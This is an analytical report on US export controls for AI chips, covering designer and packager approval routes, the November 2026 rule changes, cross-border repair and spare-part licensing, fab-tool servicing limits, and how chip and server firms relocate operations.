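Approved designers are those BIS names in supplement no. 6 to part 740 of the EAR. The January 2025 list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Cerebras and large cloud companies that design their own chips, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Other designers can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, and a committee of several agencies decides.

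The applicant has to describe its ownership, its ties to governments and militaries, and each advanced chip it expects to design. It must also agree to let US officials inspect its premises. Companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country can't be approved. A refusal doesn't create a new licence requirement, and the applicant can try again. BIS can suspend or revoke the status, and a company that changes hands has to ask for its listing to be modified.

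Authorized status was meant to be easier to get, and until 13 April 2026 designers that met two conditions had it without applying. First, a designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly members of the international export control arrangements, and neither it nor its ultimate parent could be in Macau or a D:5 country. Second, it had to agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

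The foundry passes that information on every quarter, with the designer's name, the chips and quantities sold, and a completed vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether the customer lacks a website, shares managers with a listed company or is overpaying, and whether the goods are going to a freight forwarder. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate before it ships.

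BIS's explanation of the reporting deadlines differs slightly from the regulation. For the quarter ending 31 July, for example, BIS says the report is due by 31 August, but the regulation allows 30 days, which ends on 30 August. A foundry that files by 30 August, 30 November, 28 February and 30 May meets both versions.

Under the January 2025 timetable, after 13 April 2026 a designer had to apply for approval as well as meet the old conditions, and its authorized status lasted only 180 days from the application. BIS scheduled a further document on the rule for publication on 9 April 2026, according to its notices, so a designer has to check the current text of Note 1 to 3A090.a before relying on these dates.

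If the 180-day limit still applies, a designer could be left without either status through no fault of its own. BIS takes months over many licence applications, and the approval committee does not have to finish within 180 days. A French designer whose application takes 210 days would have neither status for the last 30. Its small chips could still pass on an attestation, but its large ones would need a licence. A designer should apply well before tape-out and ask its foundry to confirm which status it holds on the day the wafers are due to leave.

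### What an approved OSAT can and can't do

The January 2025 list of approved OSATs, in supplement no. 7 to part 740, had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and smaller firms in Taiwan and South Korea. King Yuan Electronics, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, was not on it. That doesn't matter for Nvidia's products, since Nvidia's own status overcomes the presumption, but it would matter to an unapproved designer that hoped to use King Yuan for packaging.

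An approved OSAT can attest to a chip's transistor count, which lets a small chip avoid the 3A090.a category, but the OSAT's approval doesn't replace a licence for shipping chips to its plant. The 2025 list of approved OSATs includes KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, and shipments of AI chips to both countries have needed a licence since November 2026. A foundry that sends 3A090.a dies to such a plant has to use ACM, which requires the dies to have an approved or authorized designer.

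BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, about 1% of the number it handled in 2023. The estimate was low because companies in A:1, A:5 and Taiwan account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue and could use one of the routes around the presumption.

### What BIS removed in November 2026

National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule closed both attestation routes to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. A foundry or OSAT can no longer use transistor counts to overcome the presumption for these designers, which generally need approved or authorized status however small their chips are.

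The new foundry control in section 744.23 gave the 2025 rule practical effect again. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement in May 2025, a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a probably needed no licence in practice to go from Taiwan to South Korea. It now needs one unless the designer has one of the two statuses.

If the start-up designing the camera chip were Malaysian instead of French, Amkor could still count 14 billion transistors, but its attestation would no longer help. The start-up could not become authorized, because Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Unless BIS approved the start-up, TSMC would need a licence to send the dies to Amkor, and Amkor would need another to send the finished chips to the customer.

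| Chip and designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion transistors, unlisted French designer | Amkor's attestation is enough | Amkor's attestation is enough |
| 14 billion transistors, unlisted Malaysian designer | Amkor's attestation is enough | Approval, or a licence for every destination |
| 114 billion with HBM, unlisted French designer | Designer status, or treatment as 3A090.a | Designer status, or a licence for every destination |
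| 114 billion with HBM, Nvidia | 3A090.a under the ordinary destination rules | 3A090.a under the ordinary destination rules |

BIS removed two routes for the affected designers and left them in place for others. National Law Review's statements that the rule "removes" and "narrows" the routes are therefore consistent, as is Morrison Foerster's description of narrower options. Both accounts also treat the designer's location and its parent's headquarters as separate tests. A designer that fails either one is affected, so the rule covers a design company in Taipei with a Singaporean parent.

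A more important difference is which countries' designers the change covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarizes it as applying to designers in "destinations which face a license requirement" for AI chips, while National Law Review lists the country groups. The two give the same answer for most countries, but Israel is in group D:4 and is exempt from the licence requirement for AI chips because it is also in A:6. An Israeli designer with a small chip could therefore still use an attestation under BIS's summary but not under National Law Review's list.

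The regulation's text takes precedence over both descriptions, so an Israeli designer should have a lawyer check whether Note 1 to 3A090.a exempts A:6 countries. Until then, it is safer to assume that the attestation routes are closed. If the designer wrongly assumed they were open, TSMC or its packager would be liable for a violation, and neither is likely to take that risk for a small customer.

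### Israeli designers

The disagreement doesn't affect large chips, because no attestation could help them. As Holland & Knight note, Israel is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5, so an Israeli company with an AI accelerator can avoid the new licence requirement only with BIS's approval. None of the 33 designers on the January 2025 list has its headquarters in Israel.

The rules will disrupt some companies more than others. Nvidia and Intel both have large design teams in Israel, but they are approved companies with American parents, so their Israeli projects should continue as before. An independent Israeli start-up lacks that protection, though it could solve the problem by selling itself to an approved company. Moving its headquarters to an A:1 or A:5 country might also help it qualify as an authorized designer. However, BIS describes the test for that status in one place by where the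 designer is headquartered and in another by where it is located, so a company that kept its engineers in Israel might pass the first version and fail the second.

### Foundries and packagers in South Korea

Export rules affect South Korean companies through their customers. Samsung and the Korean packagers Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco are on the January 2025 list of approved OSATs. A designer without approved status of its own could have a Korean packager clear its chip without waiting for BIS. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) calls this a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries and reports fears that its closure will hurt Samsung's foundry business as well as the packagers.

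Samsung's foundry can no longer package chips for the affected designers and attest to the count itself, or send the dies to an approved packager to do so. Korean firms keep their business with unapproved designers in Europe, Japan and other places outside the affected groups, and nothing changes for approved customers such as Nvidia or Qualcomm. The loss therefore depends on how much advanced work comes from designers in Southeast Asia and, above all, from designers with Chinese parent companies.

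Chinese customers may matter more. A designer whose ultimate parent is in China cannot be approved or authorized. If National Law Review's list is right, every advanced logic chip such a designer orders now needs a licence whatever its destination, even if it is a phone or car processor. Before November, an approved OSAT could clear such chips if they had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC had already stopped working with some Chinese designers, and the rule makes it harder for Samsung to take their orders.

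### BIS's reasons for the change

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced plants in third countries. Lee's Korean report describes the aim more specifically as stopping Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere.

This goes further than the reasoning of January 2025. BIS then trusted a count from an approved packager no matter who had placed the order, since a shell company can't alter the number of transistors that Amkor finds in a package. If the count was reliable in 2025, a Singaporean address doesn't make it less reliable in 2026, but the address does affect the chance that somebody ordered the chip for a hidden Chinese buyer. The arithmetic for a 200-square-millimetre die shows why BIS might care about that even when the count is low,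 because a buyer could order many small, fast chips, all under the limit, and link them together.

The rule also stops harmless chips. A Malaysian camera-chip designer has to go through the same approval process as a company that might be a front for a Chinese AI laboratory. BIS could have kept the attestation route for chips that also have a low TPP, and foundries could propose such an exemption during the comment period. They would need to show that they can measure the TPP of finished chips themselves, because the difficulty of doing so was one of BIS's reasons for counting transistors.

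National Law Review advises foundries and OSATs to screen their design customers again, by location and by ultimate parent. A single check will not be enough, because a customer's ownership can change. If a Singaporean group buys the French camera-chip company, Amkor's attestation no longer applies from that day, even though the chip, the plant and the customer's office have not changed.

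## Repairing and replacing parts across borders

Some accelerators fail within weeks of entering service in a data centre, and a faulty module often goes back across the same borders it crossed when new. Each trip needs its own export check. Chipmaking machines are harder to maintain, because a chip plant needs spare parts and visiting engineers all year.

### From a fault to a replacement

The first sign of a fault is usually an error code. Nvidia's driver logs numbered codes, called XIDs, when a card drops out of the system, has a memory error that can't be corrected, or loses an NVLink connection to another accelerator. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operating report on a cluster of 504 accelerators, covers only faults that produce these codes. A single fault can stop a whole training job because the accelerators work in step and wait for each other's results.

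A typical repair then goes through these stages:

1. The operator takes the server out of service, restarts it, reseats the module and runs diagnostics. Many cases end here, since a loose cable or a driver error can look like a bad chip.
2. If the fault stays with the module, a technician fits a spare. On an eight-chip H100 baseboard, that means changing one module. In Nvidia's rack systems, one board carries two accelerators and a central processor, so a single bad chip can send working ones away with it.
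3. The operator requests an RMA with the serial number and logs, and ships the module. Some suppliers send the replacement first, which they call advance exchange.
4. The repair centre tests the module and replaces board parts such as voltage regulators and connectors. It can't change a failed memory stack, because the stack is sealed in the same package as the processor. It has to fit a whole new package or scrap the module.
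5. The chip company sends some failed packages to the packager, foundry or memory maker for failure analysis. Engineers look for cracks with X-rays and ultrasound, trace the fault electrically and then cut the package open.

The last stage matters even though it involves few chips, because if a licence problem holds up ten failed chips, the factory may go on making chips with the same defect.

Much of a server's downtime depends on outsiders. At a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on how fast servers came back, and users reserved backup capacity to protect their jobs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that in a cluster of thousands of GPUs, machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again even after repair, so the cluster's operators excluded them from large training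 runs. The cause might be a part that wasn't repaired, such as a power supply or a connector on the server side.

### Returns from a cluster of 10,000

Operators rarely publish how many modules they send back. They publish figures on interruptions, which also include network, software and cooling faults, so these figures give only a range for returns. The table scales several of these figures to 10,000 accelerators running for a year.

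| Published figure | What it counts | Events a year per 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| A 3,000-GPU cluster with at best 56.6 hours between failures | Failures of the cluster | About 520 |
| Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3: 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s | Processor and memory faults only | About 910 |
| A 100,000-GPU cluster with a failure every 30 minutes | All failures, estimated | About 1,750 |
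| IBM: 2% to 5% a month, if the unit is an eight-GPU server | Hardware failures | 300 to 750 |
| IBM: the same rate, if the unit is one GPU | Hardware failures | 2,400 to 6,000 |

The first row comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) and the third from *From Detection to Recovery*, and both papers take their figures from earlier work. The IBM rate appears in *ReviveMoE* (2026), which reports that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor but doesn't specify whether the rate is per server or per GPU. Per server is more likely, because that reading is close to the other rows and the per-GPU reading is far above them.

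Meta's figure is the most useful for estimating returns because it counts accelerator faults separately from other faults. It works out to faults in about 9% of accelerators a year. Some of those faults clear after a reset, or after the chip stops using a bad row of memory. Assuming half of them lead to a return, the cluster sends back about 450 modules a year, or nearly nine a week.

*AIReSim* (2026) describes how hardware failures tend to follow a "bathtub" curve, high at the start, low in the middle and high again as parts wear out. Returns are therefore uneven, and a new cluster needs more spares in its first months than the yearly average implies. The paper also cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that the average time between memory errors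 was 3.2 times shorter on the H100 than on the older A100.

### Which trips need a licence

Whether a shipment needs a licence usually depends on its destination, so a faulty module may not need one to be sent out even though its replacement needs one to be sent back. The table assumes an H100-class module, a designer with approved status, and companies that aren't Chinese-owned or on the Entity List. Unless otherwise noted, it also assumes that the data centres do no significant work for Chinese customers.

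| Trip | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faulty module from Thailand to a repair centre in Taiwan | No licence |
| Replacement from Taiwan to a Thai-owned data centre in Thailand | Licence, unless the replacement exception covers it |
| Replacement from Taiwan to an American-owned data centre in Thailand | No licence, but a monthly report |
| Faulty module from Texas to a Taiwanese-owned repair centre in Malaysia | Licence, unless the temporary export exception covers it |
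| Failed package from Taiwan to a memory maker in South Korea for analysis | No licence |
| Replacement to any data centre giving Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP | Licence, with no exception |

The replacement exception is License Exception RPL. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* describes it as authorizing exports and reexports for "one-for-one replacement of parts". BIS's licensing staff wrote *How to use license exception RPL* mainly for companies that ship pumps and valves, and they limit the parts route to the immediate repair of equipment already abroad. The main conditions are:

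- The original equipment must have reached its user lawfully.
- The replacement can't improve the equipment's performance. If the supplier has run out of A100s, it can't use RPL to send an H100 instead.
- The owner must destroy the faulty part or return it promptly.
- The exporter can't use RPL to build up a stock of spares abroad. It may replace spares that BIS authorized with the original delivery, as the owner uses them.

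Under the last condition, RPL allows exporters to refill an authorized stock of spares but not to create one, so anyone applying for a licence to deliver servers should include the spares in the application.

A separate part of License Exception RPL lets a repair centre send a serviced item back to the country it came from. License Exception TMP, which covers temporary exports, has a clause for goods sent abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. The goods normally have to return within a year.

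Both remain on the short list of exceptions that firms may use for advanced chips. In the July 2026 text on eCFR, the list applies even to shipments to China, but firms may use TMP only under that repair clause. On paper, an American owner could send a faulty module to a Chinese repair centre and get it back, and a Chinese company that lawfully bought an H800 in 2023 could receive a matching part. The controls on supercomputers, listed companies and other users still apply and allow fewer exceptions. A firm should get written advice from BIS before sending anything to China on this basis.

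License Exception ACM is of limited use for repairs because it covers only development, production and storage, and the EAR classes repair as "use" of an item, alongside operation and maintenance. A supplier can use ACM to bring spares into a private warehouse in Penang, but it doesn't cover delivering them from there to a data centre or the work of a repair shop next door. License Exception RPL may not cover that delivery either, because the November rule controls shipments within Malaysia as well as into it, while RPL's opening sentence mentions only exports and reexports. A supplier with a spares depot in one of the five newly controlled countries should ask BIS whether RPL covers deliveries from the depot.

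### Permission to keep servicing chips already in use

In September 2022, BIS gave Nvidia until 1 March 2023 to make the exports it needed to support American customers of the A100. Tom's Hardware read this as giving Nvidia six months to look for new repair partners outside China. In its summary of the permission, Nvidia mentioned only exports, unlike in its wording for the H100. Read literally, the summary didn't cover parts shipped to China from Taiwan, though the authorization itself may have been broader.

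The general licence that BIS issued that October for work in China covered inspection and testing, which would include finding a fault, but it did not cover repair.

Repairs can also break US export rules when nothing crosses a border. Under the EAR's General Prohibition Ten, nobody may store, use, transport or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone violated the rules in supplying it. For example, a technician can break US law by replacing a voltage regulator on an H100 they know was smuggled.

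That prohibition probably explains why BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test let bona fide data centres keep servicing the chips they had. Otherwise, a data centre that had received chips without the required licence would have had reason to fear that running or repairing them was a violation.

The concession covers only equipment already in place, so shipping a replacement module from Taiwan is a new reexport and needs its own licence or exception. It also covers only operators whose other activities comply with the EAR. An operator above the 12 million TPP limit shouldn't rely on the May guidance after its licence deadline in February 2027.

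### Independent repair in China

Nvidia can't support chips that reached China unlawfully, and small Chinese firms now repair them instead. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen companies were repairing restricted Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s. One Shenzhen business, which had long repaired gaming cards, said it had started working on AI chips in late 2024 and was handling up to 500 a month. Repairers said they tested software, traced memory faults and replaced broken components.

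These figures come from the businesses themselves, and no outsider appears to have checked them. Five hundred a month is 6,000 a year. At the return rates above, 4.5% to 9% a year, that firm's customers would need to own about 67,000 to 133,000 accelerators. Either China had a large number of restricted accelerators or the firm was describing its best month. Some modules probably came back more than once, which would lower the estimate.

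An independent shop can fix a board, but it has no supply of new processor packages. When a package fails, the shop can only replace it with one from another broken module, so the stock of working chips shrinks. Nvidia has argued that running restricted products without its approved support makes no technical or economic sense. It has a commercial interest in saying so, and judging by the repairers' orders, their customers seem to disagree.

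China also has a large fleet of lawful chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, although it has stopped selling the H200 there under licence. Owners of these chips can ask for ordinary warranty service, and suppliers can use RPL where its conditions are met.

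### Why chip plants depend on their toolmakers

A data centre that can't get replacements loses capacity slowly. If 4.5% of its modules fail each year, it still has about 87% of them after three years. A chip plant can tolerate much less disruption. Plasma erodes the parts inside an etching machine, so the plant replaces them on a schedule. A lithography scanner needs recalibration, software updates and new optical and laser parts. The toolmaker's engineers often work inside the plant. When one machine drifts out of tolerance, the share of good chips falls on every wafer that passes through it.

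A limit on servicing can act faster than a ban on sales because it affects production lines that are already running, while a sales ban blocks new lines that would have taken a year or more to install. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports a claim that yields in Chinese plants would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest flash memory maker, is a reason to doubt that timetable. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its plant in October 2022, according to press reports at the time. YMTC's share of China's market for NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, still rose from 28% for the whole of 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures in The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. NAND depends less on the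 finest lithography than AI processors do, so a processor plant might suffer more. Chinese plants have also had four years to stockpile parts and find local suppliers.

### The rules on servicing tools

The US restricts servicing abroad by controlling people, parts and software. In October 2022, BIS began to require licences for "U.S. persons" who support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so the rule reached engineers at foreign companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The companies still need licences for controlled goods.

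In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking tools. It also clarified that a software key, including one that renews an existing licence, has the same classification as the software it unlocks. Export rules can therefore block a renewal for a plant whose design software or inspection tools run on yearly keys, even though no part is shipped.

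BIS left tools from the Netherlands and Japan to those governments' controls. In September 2024, licensing for two ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, moved from the US government to the Dutch government, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against further US legislation that draws on ASML's disclosures. Immersion scanners print finer patterns by passing light through a film of water. They belong to the class of deep ultraviolet machines, more than 300 of which are thought to be running in Chinese plants, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

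The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to match US restrictions on these tools and apply US rules to foreign machines if they don't. The version introduced in April 2026 would have ended maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML machines already in China. IO+ puts ASML's service revenue there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Critics of the bill argue that Chinese chipmakers would respond by dismantling and copying the machines. That would be a slow way to replace a scanner, but it could speed up the work of Chinese parts makers.

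By early December, the bill had changed in ASML's favour. Eastland reports that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban, and that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package. The package had not yet passed, and the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill in November.

The benefit of the softer wording depends on how Washington would review the applications. Plant operators can't predict which part will break next. If they applied after each breakdown and waited 62 days, the 2025 average for all BIS licences, a scanner would stand idle for two months. A licence covering a year's maintenance would avoid most of that delay.

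### Korean-owned plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix already work under yearly licences. Until they lost the status at the end of 2025, their Chinese plants were "validated end-users", which could receive approved American tools and parts without a licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department called this arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but did not intend to approve extra capacity or better technology.

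In December 2025, BIS issued a 2026 licence for SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, with a limit on the quantity of equipment. When The Standard reported on it in 2026, BIS had not yet issued the 2027 licence. A plant on yearly licences needs more than a year's parts from each one in case the next is late. If the next licence arrives eight weeks late, the plant must run for 60 weeks on a 52-week allowance, so it needs about 15% more parts than it would use in a year, which a strict quantity limit may not allow.

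The boundary between maintenance and upgrading is unclear. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant, which makes about 40% of its NAND, from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286. The Straits Times reports a target of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. Samsung says the work complies with US rules and adds no capacity, but adding layers increases the data each wafer can store. One of the newspaper's sources said SK Hynix has permission to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian. Reuters, which reported the story, couldn't establish which equipment licences the two companies hold for the work.

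Samsung and SK Hynix are preparing for a worse outcome. They are raising spending on equipment at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They also began testing etching machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC about two years ago, according to unnamed sources cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, has made a new US factory conditional on a licence for more tools in Dalian, an offer few firms could match.

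### Spares, local repair or exchange

A data centre operator can hold more spares, repair modules locally or exchange them with the supplier. The number of spares it needs depends mainly on how long a failed module takes to come back as a working one:

modules in the repair loop = returns per year × loop time in days ÷ 365

The table uses 450 returns a year from a cluster of 10,000. The loop takes 30 days, plus any wait for a licence. The last column adds two standard deviations, which should cover about 98% of cases if failures occur independently.

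| Method | Loop time | Average in the loop | Spares to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, no licence needed | 30 days | 37 | 49 |
| Exchange, 62-day licence each time | 92 days | 113 | 135 |
| Exchange, 210-day licence each time | 240 days | 296 | 330 |
| 40% repaired locally in 14 days, the rest as in the row above | 14 or 240 days | 184 | 212 |

At an assumed $30,000 a module, 330 spares cost about $10 million, or 3.3% of the cost of the cluster's accelerators. That is cheap for an operator that expects trouble getting licences, as long as BIS authorizes the spares at the start. The estimate of 330 spares is too low for a new cluster or a bad batch, because those failures aren't independent.

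Exchanging failed modules for replacements suits most operators outside China. It needs no local repair skills and fits RPL closely, but someone must track every serial number to show that each failed module was returned or shredded. These records may soon matter more, because the Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.

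Local repair saves the most time where replacements need licences, but it can only fix faults on the board. The repair centre also needs diagnostic software and circuit drawings, which can be controlled technology. Whether sharing them with the centre requires a licence depends as much on its staff's nationalities as on its location.

Chip plants have fewer options because they don't send scanners back for exchange. They can stock parts, buy from several suppliers and train their own staff to do routine maintenance. In China, the training can need a licence if the toolmaker's engineers or manuals pass on controlled technology.

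## Moving operations to another country

A firm that can't get a licence for a site can move the work somewhere the requirement doesn't apply. It then no longer has to wait for BIS to process its licences, unless BIS later restricts the new location too. Firms seldom move everything at once. A company might move its warehouse out of Hong Kong but leave its engineers in Shanghai, because the two raise different licensing problems.

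### What each move solves

The times in this table are planning assumptions for one product line. The overlap is the period when the firm pays for both sites.

| What moves | Licence problem it solves | Main cost | Time | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse and order fulfilment | Stocking chips in a restricted place | Stock held twice, customs registration | 2 to 4 months | 1 to 2 months |
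| Testing | Sending chips to a restricted place for checks | Test machines, trial runs | 4 to 9 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Board and server assembly, existing plant | Sending chips to a restricted place for production | Tooling, requalification | 3 to 8 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Board and server assembly, new plant | The same | Building, power supply, hiring | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Engineering staff | Sending samples and technology to a restricted place | Pay, visas, people who refuse to go | 6 to 18 months | 3 to 6 months |
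| Legal headquarters | Licences triggered by the company's own nationality | Tax, lawyers, shareholder approval | 6 to 12 months | None |

A warehouse is the easiest operation to move because nobody has to requalify the product. Hong Kong counts as China under the EAR, so stocking accelerators there requires a licence even if most of them will end up in Europe. The EAR treats chips that only pass through Hong Kong as exports to their final destination, but a firm that stores chips there before it has a buyer has no other destination to declare. Stock already in Hong Kong can usually be moved to Taiwan without a licence.

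Testing takes longer because the firm has to show that the new site accepts and rejects the same chips as the old one. Suppose the old site rejects 5% of chips and the firm wants to detect a difference of one percentage point. If each site tests *n* different chips, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n*). For 1.96 standard errors to equal one percentage point, *n* must be about 3,650 at each site. Running the same chips through both sites requires fewer chips, but they then have to go to the old site, and that shipment may need a licence. A firm that qualifies its second site before a rule takes effect avoids this problem.

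Moving board and server assembly often means asking the same contract manufacturer to use another of its plants. That plant has to repeat the board tests, and it needs enough electricity and cooling to run finished racks that each draw more than 100 kilowatts. An existing plant without enough of either may take as long to get ready as a new one.

Moving engineers solves the problem of getting hardware to them, but the firm may still need a licence to share controlled technology with them. The rule on releases to foreign employees depends on nationality, so it still treats a Chinese citizen who moves from Shanghai to Taipei as Chinese. BIS's October 2023 rule exempted such releases from its regional licence requirement for AI chip technology, but other technology controls have no such exemption. A firm should check the current text of section 742.6 before it pays for anyone's move.

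A new legal headquarters affects only the checks that depend on nationality, such as the headquarters test, the ownership conditions in License Exception ACM (the standing permission for manufacturing) and authorized status for chip designers. The company has to move its ultimate parent, because a new subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen still fails these tests. Even moving the parent may not satisfy a supplier that is checking a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight read the November 2026 rule as requiring suppliers to consider who controls those customers as well as who owns them. A company that changes its address but keeps sending chips to a restricted owner is evading the rules.

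A company also needs legal permission to keep supplying the old site while the new one starts up. When a licence requirement takes effect immediately, as it did for Nvidia in August 2022, the old site can't receive new chips without that permission. BIS's temporary permissions suggest how long it thinks an orderly exit takes. The first general licence for work in China lasted about six months, and Nvidia's permission for its Hong Kong logistics lasted a year.

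The cost of a move can be estimated as:

cost = one-off costs + weekly cost of the old site × weeks of overlap

If new tooling and testing cost $15 million and keeping the old line open for 13 weeks costs $400,000 a week, the move costs $20.2 million. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about 25 minutes, based on its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. A start-up with sales of $2 million a week would need ten weeks' sales to pay for the move, so it may have to wait for a licence where a large company could move instead.

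### What Nvidia moved

In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia said it had moved some testing, validation, and supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong. It had warned in August 2022 that it might do so. The report doesn't give the new locations, the cost or the dates of the individual moves.

Under the permissions of September 2022, Nvidia could fulfil A100 and H100 orders through Hong Kong until 1 September 2023, so it had a year to set up another route for those products. All the moves it reported took place within about 17 months of the notice, and some may have finished much sooner.

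The operations that moved are consistent with the problem Nvidia described in 2022, because testing and validation need working chips and distribution needs stock. Engineers who write software or design circuits don't always need restricted hardware on their desks, and Nvidia kept many of them in China. Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that Nvidia's staff there had grown from about 3,000 to about 4,000 during the year. When the press reported in May 2025 that Nvidia was planning a research centre in Shanghai, the company said it was not sending chip designs to China to be modified for the export rules.

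Nvidia's revenue by billing address is a poor guide to where its goods go. Its revenue booked through Singapore was $104 billion in 2025, up 72%, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The Singapore unit also records some revenue from Taiwan and China, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue by billing address but less than 2% by shipments, because customers centralized their invoices there and sent the hardware elsewhere.

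Nvidia still treats relocation as a risk. In its risk factors, as copied on TipRanks, it warns that export controls could harm its "manufacturing, testing and warehousing locations and options". The warning covers controls on any country, including those Nvidia moved to and those it left.

### Graphics cards and servers

PC Partner, which makes graphics cards under the Zotac, Inno3D and Manli brands, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Singapore and listed its shares there in late 2024. Press reports described a new factory in Indonesia. The company kept its large plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

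Trade press attributed PC Partner's move to US export rules, and the dates support that. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of its generation, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 limit for gaming chips. From November 2023, a company headquartered in Hong Kong needed a licence to receive such chips at any of its plants, including those outside China. Neither a Singapore headquarters nor an Indonesian plant triggered that requirement. PC Partner moved its headquarters in about a year, near the top of the range in the table above.

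The move didn't help the Dongguan plant, because the licence requirement for China also applies to plants there that belong to Singaporean companies. The November 2026 rule then covered Singapore and Indonesia too. PC Partner's Indonesian plant can probably still receive Nvidia's chips under ACM. If BIS decided that somebody in Hong Kong still ran the company, the plant would lose that permission.

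Server makers left China earlier and for a different reason, which was US tariffs on Chinese-made server parts. The tariffs took effect in September 2018 and rose to 25% in May 2019. Bloomberg reported in June 2019 that Google had already shifted much of its production of US-bound motherboards to Taiwan. That was less than nine months after the first tariff took effect, though the suppliers already had plants in Taiwan.

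Other manufacturers followed the same route, then expanded into more countries. Quanta expanded in Taiwan and opened a plant in Thailand. Wiwynn, which builds servers for cloud companies, set up operations in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and Johor, Malaysia. In October 2024, Foxconn announced a plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, to build servers with Nvidia's GB200, the Blackwell-generation product that preceded Vera Rubin. Nikkei Asia reported in October 2025 that Microsoft wanted suppliers to make its new servers, including many of the parts, outside China from 2026, and that Google was asking partners to expand server work in Thailand.

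These tariff-driven moves show that cloud companies can persuade suppliers to change countries, but they are weak evidence of how fast a firm could escape an export rule. A tariff makes shipments more expensive but lets the old plant keep producing while the new one starts up, whereas a licence requirement can stop chips from reaching the old plant on the day it takes effect. The moves did help later, because many servers for American customers were already coming from Taiwan and Mexico when the chip controls began.

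### Whether firms find new partners

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines how US restrictions on Chinese companies affected their American suppliers. It uses the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies to the Entity List, and compares those companies' American suppliers with similar firms that had no such customers.

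The affected suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers more often, including customers that BIS had not listed. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% on average around the announcements, a total loss of about $130 billion. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

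The result is about sellers looking for buyers, so it can't be used to estimate how long a chip company would take to find another board maker. Nvidia's experience was also very different, because demand for accelerators after 2022 far exceeded what it could make. The study is more useful for judging a firm's small suppliers. A connector maker that loses its Chinese customers, for example, may have less money to open a plant near the chip company's new site.

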